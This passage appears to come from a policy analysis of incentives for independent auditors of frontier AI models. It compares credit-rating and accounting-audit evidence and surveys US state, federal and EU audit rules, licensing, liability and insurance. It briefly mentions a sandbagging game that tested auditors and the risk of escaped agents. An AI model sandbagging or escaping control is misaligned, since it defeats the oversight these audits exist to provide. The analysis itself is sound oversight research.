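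Credit rating agencies have long had two such audiences. Companies pay the agencies to rate their bonds and want high ratings, while investors read the ratings for free and want accurate ones. The agencies say that reputation keeps them honest. Thomas McGuire, a former Moody's executive, said in 1995 that the company's track record was "our bread and butter". Reputation should also work relatively well for ratings, because investors eventually see which bonds default.

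Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, challenged Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare across industries how the two older agencies' ratings changed between 1995 and 2006.

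The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch's share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in its share was associated with an average rise of 0.19 of a notch, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a notch, for example from A− to A. With detailed controls for each company's finances, the effect was closer to one in nine. Ratings also became less closely related to bond yields, and S&P's became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high.

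Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect theirs. But Fitch did not enter industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allow for unobserved differences between industries and find no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. The effect of competition on corporate bond ratings is therefore in doubt.

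A mistake at S&P provides cleaner evidence. In July 2011 the agency found inconsistencies in how it rated one kind of security backed by commercial mortgages, and withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal about to close. The deal failed, and for more than a year issuers did not hire S&P to rate such securities. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) compares S&P's later ratings with those Moody's and Fitch gave the same securities.

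S&P's ratings became 0.1 to 0.3 notches higher than its rivals'. The difference was larger for big deals and important issuers, and it did not appear in other types of commercial mortgage securities, where S&P had kept its business. The published version, *Reputations and credit ratings* (2020), adds that the number of deals S&P was hired to rate partly recovered.

Losing its reputation therefore seems to have made S&P more lenient. Contingent access could have the same effect. An auditor that lost access after poor work would want it back, and if developers decided whether to restore it, leniency might be the quickest way to regain it.

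An issuer can also shop for ratings by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and hiring the most favorable. Cohen (2011), in *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market*, warns that this can bias ratings upward and weaken agencies' incentive to be accurate. Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares rating shopping to an auction in which each agency's bid is the standard it sets for a top rating. Published ratings are then too high because investors see only the most favorable ones and because agencies lower their standards to win the work.

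Shopping for ratings cannot easily explain Becker and Milbourn's results, because Moody's and S&P could use public accounts to rate nearly all corporate bonds, and did so whether or not the issuer paid. But rating a pool of mortgages requires information that the issuer can withhold, just as auditing a frontier model requires information that the developer can withhold. METR's 2026 pilot allowed a mild form of shopping, because a developer could read METR's private report and then leave silently.

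The number of clients also matters. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (2015) models an agency that wants investors to think it credible and issuers to think it lenient. The temptation to inflate ratings is strongest where there are few issuers, because each one brings repeat business and remembers how the agency treated it. Auditors of frontier AI developers have even fewer potential clients.

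More auditors would not necessarily help. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurance ratings became more informative when a second agency challenged a monopoly. Ho (2019) finds that the quality of financial audits is highest when competition is moderate. A monopolist has little reason to try, while intense competition leaves an auditor with little profit to protect. Frontier AI probably has too few auditors, so some new ones would help, provided they did not compete by being lenient with developers.

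### Mission and crowding out

Some auditors would search hard even if nobody learned what they had missed, because they want to prevent harm. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak study workers who care about their organization's mission. A worker who shares the mission gains something from success besides pay, so the employer can offer a smaller bonus and still get more effort. Matching workers to organizations whose aims they share is therefore important.

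If finding a flaw is worth m to the auditor for its own sake, the condition becomes D × (V + sL + m) ≥ c. With invented figures of m = $1 million and sL = $500,000, the access value required falls to $1.5 million. Unlike sL, m does not shrink when misses stay hidden, so auditors who care about finding flaws are especially useful for rare risks.

Motivation has drawbacks too. An auditor convinced that AI is dangerous may work hard but be too quick to believe weak evidence, so someone else still has to verify its findings. Staff who care about the mission may also think they can serve it better by doing research than by reading more transcripts.

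Rewards can weaken this kind of motivation, an effect that economists call crowding out. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe an experiment at Israeli day-care centers where parents often picked up their children late. When some centers introduced a small fine, late pickups there roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were paying for the extra time. Late pickups did not fall again when the fine ended.

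Contingent access could have a similar effect if it led auditors to see a thorough search as something they do in exchange for access, not as a duty. It would strengthen the incentive only if it added more to V than it took from m. If it destroyed all $1 million of the motivation of the auditor above, a conditional privilege worth $800,000 would weaken the incentive, while one worth $2 million would strengthen it. Small rewards are therefore riskier than large ones when an auditor is already motivated, which is a problem because small changes in access are also the easiest to offer.

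The danger may be smaller with access than with cash. An auditor that wants to prevent harm values access partly because it helps find flaws, so deeper access after good work serves the same purpose as the work. But a threat to cut access could look like distrust more easily than an offer of more. Nobody seems to have tested either effect on AI auditors, and the day-care parents are a distant comparison.

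### What METR, Apollo and government institutes have to lose

METR depends on donors and on developers who are willing to give it access, and both would probably react to an embarrassing mistake. But a mistake does less harm to an organization that has promised less, and METR has not always accepted a role in which missing a flaw would count as its failure. In an undated statement, it said it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything", or to be providing meaningful oversight.

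METR's recent work commits it to more claims that could be proved wrong. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports state conclusions that later events could contradict, and its measurements of how long a task models can complete can be compared with other people's. METR itself reported that none of the figures from its test of GPT-5.6 Sol were robust. It may have done so to protect its reputation for rigor, or because it cared about the answer.

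Apollo has more commercial reasons to protect its name. It has investors, charges for its work and hopes to sell products, so it could lose customers after a public failure. Some of those customers may be developers that would like a quiet audit, and satisfying them could conflict with keeping the public's trust. We will learn more about this if Apollo's current work at OpenAI uncovers a serious flaw that OpenAI would rather not discuss.

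A government institute cannot lose clients in the same way, but ministers can cut its budget, and its staff have their own careers to protect. Dewatripont and colleagues think career concerns are particularly strong in government, where formal incentives are often crude. Their companion paper, *The economics of career concerns, part II*, finds that having several missions weakens an agency's incentives, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones it is pursuing. An institute that tests models, does research and advises ministers can blame a poor test on its other duties, which would be harder for a separate testing team with its own published record.

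Government testers may also hope to work later for the developers whose models they test. This is a good incentive if those developers want to hire people who find flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute has at least published its failures, including the auditing team's poor results in the sandbagging game. Other researchers are the people most likely to admire that, and some of them work for developers.

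## Licensing, liability and legal rights of access

Legal duties might also make auditors work hard, which is another reason to doubt premise 6. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire outside auditors and give them access, and a bill in Congress would license auditors as well. Under these rules a developer can no longer refuse access, but it still chooses the auditor and so keeps much of its influence. Licensed auditors would risk losing their licence, which the developer does not control. The risk of having to pay damages could strengthen the incentive, but few auditors could pay for a catastrophe, and the bill would protect licensed auditors from nearly all such claims.

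### What changes when access is mandatory

The American rules guarantee access to whichever auditor the developer hires, so the developer controls access through its choice of auditor. A developer that disliked an audit could not lock the auditor out halfway through, but it could hire someone else the next year. An accounting firm would then lose a fee, and a research nonprofit would lose the access that came with the job.

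A licence moves some of that power to a public body. Suppose, as before, that an auditor's access is worth $3 million, spread equally over four developers. If one developer replaces the auditor, the auditor loses access worth $750,000, but if a public body withdraws a licence the auditor needs for all four, it loses all $3 million. In the running example, that is just enough to motivate full effort in a single audit. The auditor loses less if it can still do voluntary tests without a licence.

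Mandatory access may also be worth less to an auditor than access a developer grants willingly. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on the premises. A team that wants to publish research would much prefer the terms Anthropic gave METR.

### State laws

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must hire an auditor every year and give it "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other. The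 auditor must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody licenses it, and no public body can remove it.

The developer can owe penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for them. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does careless work.

The auditor in Illinois also checks only whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, which is a narrower task than searching for flaws. A developer could comply fully and still release a model with a flaw that nobody had found. The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, which gives readers some idea of its effort.

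California passed two laws on auditors this year. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), prohibits anyone from selling or conducting an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029, unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. A voluntary test of what a model can do would probably not count as such an audit. Registration mostly requires paperwork, including a description of the auditor's standards and methods. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem. It must refer complaints about licensed accountants to the state's accountancy board.

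The second law, SB 813, has changed so much that accounts of it conflict. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers. In a lawsuit over harm, courts would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed. A rewritten version passed in August, and the governor signed it on September 9.

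The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the attorney general's role nor the presumption. The Government Operations Agency must instead set criteria by 2028 for designating private auditors as IVOs, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October, describes the two California laws as creating a licensing process. They may lead to one, but Sen. McNerney's office describes SB 813, which it wrote, as a voluntary framework.

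Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, according to Weil. Their certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely. Being one of five approved auditors could be very valuable, so the threat of losing approval would be strong if the department were willing to carry it out. But removing one would also cut the supply of approved auditors by a fifth.

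Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study IVOs and recommend how to license them. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Such auditors would learn a great deal, but they would have the same reason as auditors in Illinois to please developers if developers could choose and dismiss them.

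### The FRONTIER Act and the European code

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bipartisan bill with two kinds of audit. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months.

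Several of the bill's rules would correct problems in METR's early pilot. An IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not read it first and quietly withdraw. The IVO would also have a right to see unredacted records and systems and to interview staff, and a developer that refused could owe up to $1 million a day. IVOs would keep their supporting materials for at least five years. The government could inspect these materials on request and order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings.

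The developer would still choose its IVO. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue and revoke licences, with advice from expert panels. Congress would receive a yearly report on how many IVOs existed and how independent they were. The bill went to House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in September. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would override state audit laws for frontier developers, including the one in Illinois.

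The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They also promise to give an adequate number of evaluators, selected using published criteria, free access after release. They may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their tests or published findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Cutting off access would presumably count as technical retaliation, but a company could probably still make good past work one of its criteria for selecting evaluators.

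| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who licenses or registers it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody, but the developer can hire another each year |
| California AB 1405 | Usually the company under audit | Usually the same company | Government Operations Agency | The agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
| California SB 813 | Any company that wants an IVO | Usually the same company | Government Operations Agency | The agency |
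| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Consumer-protection department | Presumably the department |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | The Under Secretary |
| EU code (voluntary) | Developer | Not fixed, but access after release is free | Nobody | Developer, though not in retaliation |

### What an auditor could lose its licence for

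California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act take different approaches to removing auditors. Under SB 813, the agency must consider factors such as failure to follow standards, poor documentation and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's competence, all of which concern how the auditor worked. If the agency inspects auditors' logs, a diligent auditor that missed a flaw should keep its designation.

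The FRONTIER Act has similar grounds for revoking a licence, but it adds one based on results. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models the IVO verified lacked adequate precautions. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The Act makes no exception for an IVO that searched hard but missed the problem.

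In the running example, a careless auditor misses a flaw in 18% of audits and a diligent one in 8%. If every miss were discovered and led to the loss of the auditor's licence, the first of four diligent IVOs reporting every six months would lose its licence in less than two years on average. As with access, punishing every miss would also require auditors to have more at stake than inspecting their logs would.

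In practice the Under Secretary might revoke very few licences. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Without an actual disaster, it is hard to show that the risk outweighs the benefits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Without reliable measurements, an official will struggle to prove that an IVO misjudged the risk.

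The exception for problems the IVO had reported also gives IVOs a reason to report too much. An IVO that listed every conceivable weakness and recommended many remedies could more easily blame the developer later. But developers would rather hire an IVO with a short list, and Weil expects this pressure to overwhelm an auditor's fear of losing its licence.

### Damages

Unlike the loss of access or a licence, damages can take money the auditor earned elsewhere. Let h be the chance that a missed flaw leads to damages, and A the amount the auditor pays. With the reputation term sL, the condition for full effort in a single audit becomes

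**D × (V + sL + hA) ≥ c.**

In the baseline example, V + sL + hA must be at least $3 million, and reputation contributes $500,000. If an auditor that misses a flaw has a 5% chance of paying $10 million, expected damages contribute another $500,000, so the access value needed falls to $2 million. All these figures are invented.

An auditor can't pay more in damages than it owns, a limit that Steven Shavell analyzed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone who owns $10 million would pay no more for causing a $1 billion loss than for causing a $10 million one, and therefore takes too little care to prevent the larger loss. The table shows how this limit affects auditors when the chance of damages after a miss stays at 5%.

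| Most the auditor can pay | What damages contribute | Access value needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $2.4 million |
| $10 million | $500,000 | $2 million |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $0 |

Ronald Dye applied a similar idea to accountants in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (1993). In his model, an auditor is liable only if its work falls below the legal standard, and wealthier auditors have more reason to meet it. Stricter standards can make auditors less careful, because some will ignore a standard that is too expensive to meet. In the running example, an auditor with $10 million expects to pay 0.18 × 0.05 × $10 million = $90,000 if it ignores the standard. If nothing else were at stake, it would meet a standard that cost it $80,000 and ignore one that cost $100,000.

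Holding only careless auditors liable would reduce the access value needed from $2 million to $1.6 million if courts could always tell careless work from diligent work, because a diligent auditor would never pay damages. Courts would need good records to tell the difference, as an inspector would.

People harmed by an AI model might also find it hard to sue the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants were not liable for mere negligence to a lender that had relied on their report but was not their client. Courts have sometimes been more generous to plaintiffs who were physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed someone who had slipped in a pair of shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

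### Too many warnings, or no audit at all

If auditors pay for missed flaws but not for false alarms, they have a reason to raise alarms. After a diligent auditor gives a null report, there is still a 9% chance that the model has a serious flaw. If a missed flaw carries a 5% chance of having to pay $10 million, the null report costs the auditor about $45,000 in expected damages. A vague warning of a "possible serious flaw" might avoid that cost.

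The careless auditor gains even more from such a warning, because each of its null reports costs it about $92,000 and it also saves the $300,000 cost of diligence. If every auditor warned about every model, readers would learn nothing from the warnings. A penalty for unfounded warnings could prevent this. In this example, the penalty would have to exceed $50,000 before a diligent auditor would be willing to write a null report, and $112,500 before a careless one would. But proving a warning unfounded is often as hard as proving a model safe.

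Other auditors may decide not to audit. A diligent auditor in the example has a 0.4% chance of a $10 million judgment in each audit, and a 33% chance of at least one such judgment over 100 audits. An accounting firm could raise its fees to cover this risk, but METR takes no fees from developers, and its donors may not want to risk money they gave for research. The auditors most willing to do the work could be those with few assets, which have the least to lose from doing it badly.

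The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by removing most of the liability. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses related to a catastrophic risk from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that followed its obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

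The immunity would encourage cautious organizations to become IVOs, but it would reduce hA to almost nothing for merely careless ones. Careless IVOs could still lose their licences and reputations, but reputation is already a weak incentive to prevent the disasters the immunity covers, so the bill depends heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licences.

### Mandatory insurance

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk pays the resulting claims, and one that overestimates it loses the client to a competitor. The insurer could hire experts to check the developer or pay an outside auditor. It could also monitor the developer throughout the policy and make coverage depend on fixing problems. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, so it would need less technical expertise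 than a body that licensed IVOs.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers that needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Car insurers similarly fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people. In both cases, the insurers funding the tests would lose money if the results were wrong.

An insurer would not automatically know how hard its auditor had worked, but it would want true findings and have a reason to pay for checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that an undetected serious flaw has a 2% chance of leading to a $1 billion claim, which costs the insurer $20 million on average. Diligence makes detection ten percentage points more likely. If the developer fixes what the auditor finds, that diligence is worth $2 million to the insurer, almost seven times its $300,000 cost.

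The argument fails for the largest losses, as Weil acknowledges. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no private insurer could pay for an AI catastrophe on that scale. Suppose a flaw carries a 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion loss and the insurer can pay only $1 billion. Diligence would then prevent $10 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $10,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to buy a $300,000 search.

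Weil therefore proposes other measures for such losses. The law could require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster that nearly happened. Weil adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, would help prevent catastrophes too. This is probably true of break-ins and escaped agents, but less so of a model's hidden ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

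Auditors could also buy insurance, which would let them pay larger judgments. Shavell pointed out that insurance can weaken the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot see how careful its client is. An auditor's premium would therefore need to depend on inspections of its work.

### What inspections of accounting firms have achieved

The PCAOB's inspections are the closest precedent for government supervision of auditors. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors read the files of selected audits and look for work the auditor should have done but didn't. The board keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

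Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, while others refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits, which suggests that these auditors did better work and were not just issuing more warnings to protect themselves.

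Two decades of inspections have not come close to eliminating poor audits. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% at the four largest firms. Inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the average audit is probably better.

Advance warning can also spoil an inspection. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees helped senior KPMG staff obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The KPMG staff then reviewed and changed some of the audit files. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. AI auditors would be just as tempted to cheat if they had advance notice of inspections or seeded flaws.

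The government can remove a bad auditor when there are plenty of others. In 2024 the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, a small firm that it called a "sham audit mill", over audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors, but other firms could take them on. Barring one of the four largest firms would be far more disruptive, and regulators usually fine them instead. There are so few AI auditors that barring one might be similarly disruptive.

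### Would contingent access break the rules?

Illinois forbids developers from making "any payment or the amount of any payment" depend on the results of an audit. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits, and SB 813 has a similar one for IVOs. Access to a model is not a payment in the ordinary sense, so a developer could argue that these rules do not cover it. The argument would be weaker for free computing, because other customers pay for it. A developer that gave an auditor $500,000 of free tokens in exchange for a favorable report would probably break the Illinois rule.

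California's broader independence rules are a greater obstacle. AB 1405 bars an auditor from covered work if it has a "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair its independence. The bill exempts reasonable pay but does not mention access to models for the auditor's own research. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an independent verification organization (IVO) depends operationally on the company it assesses. An auditor whose most important research required one developer's models could fail either test, even if the developer never made access depend on the auditor's findings.

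Courts have not yet applied these rules, since the Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's compulsory registration in 2029. The result may depend on who controls access and how they judge the auditor. A developer that renewed access because it liked the findings would be in the weakest position. A developer that based renewal on inspections of the auditor's logs, or on the auditor's results on seeded flaws, could argue that access depended on the quality of the work, whatever the audit concluded about the real model. Rewards for verified findings would be harder to defend, because they depend directly on the audit's results.

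A public body has more freedom to punish poor work. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both provide for revoking an auditor's status, and neither treats this as a forbidden payment. But it has little power to reward good work with deeper access. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO is entitled only to the access reasonably necessary for its assessments and monitoring, however good its record. To let auditors earn early access to new models or time for their own research, a legislature would have to add that power and exempt such rewards from the independence rules.
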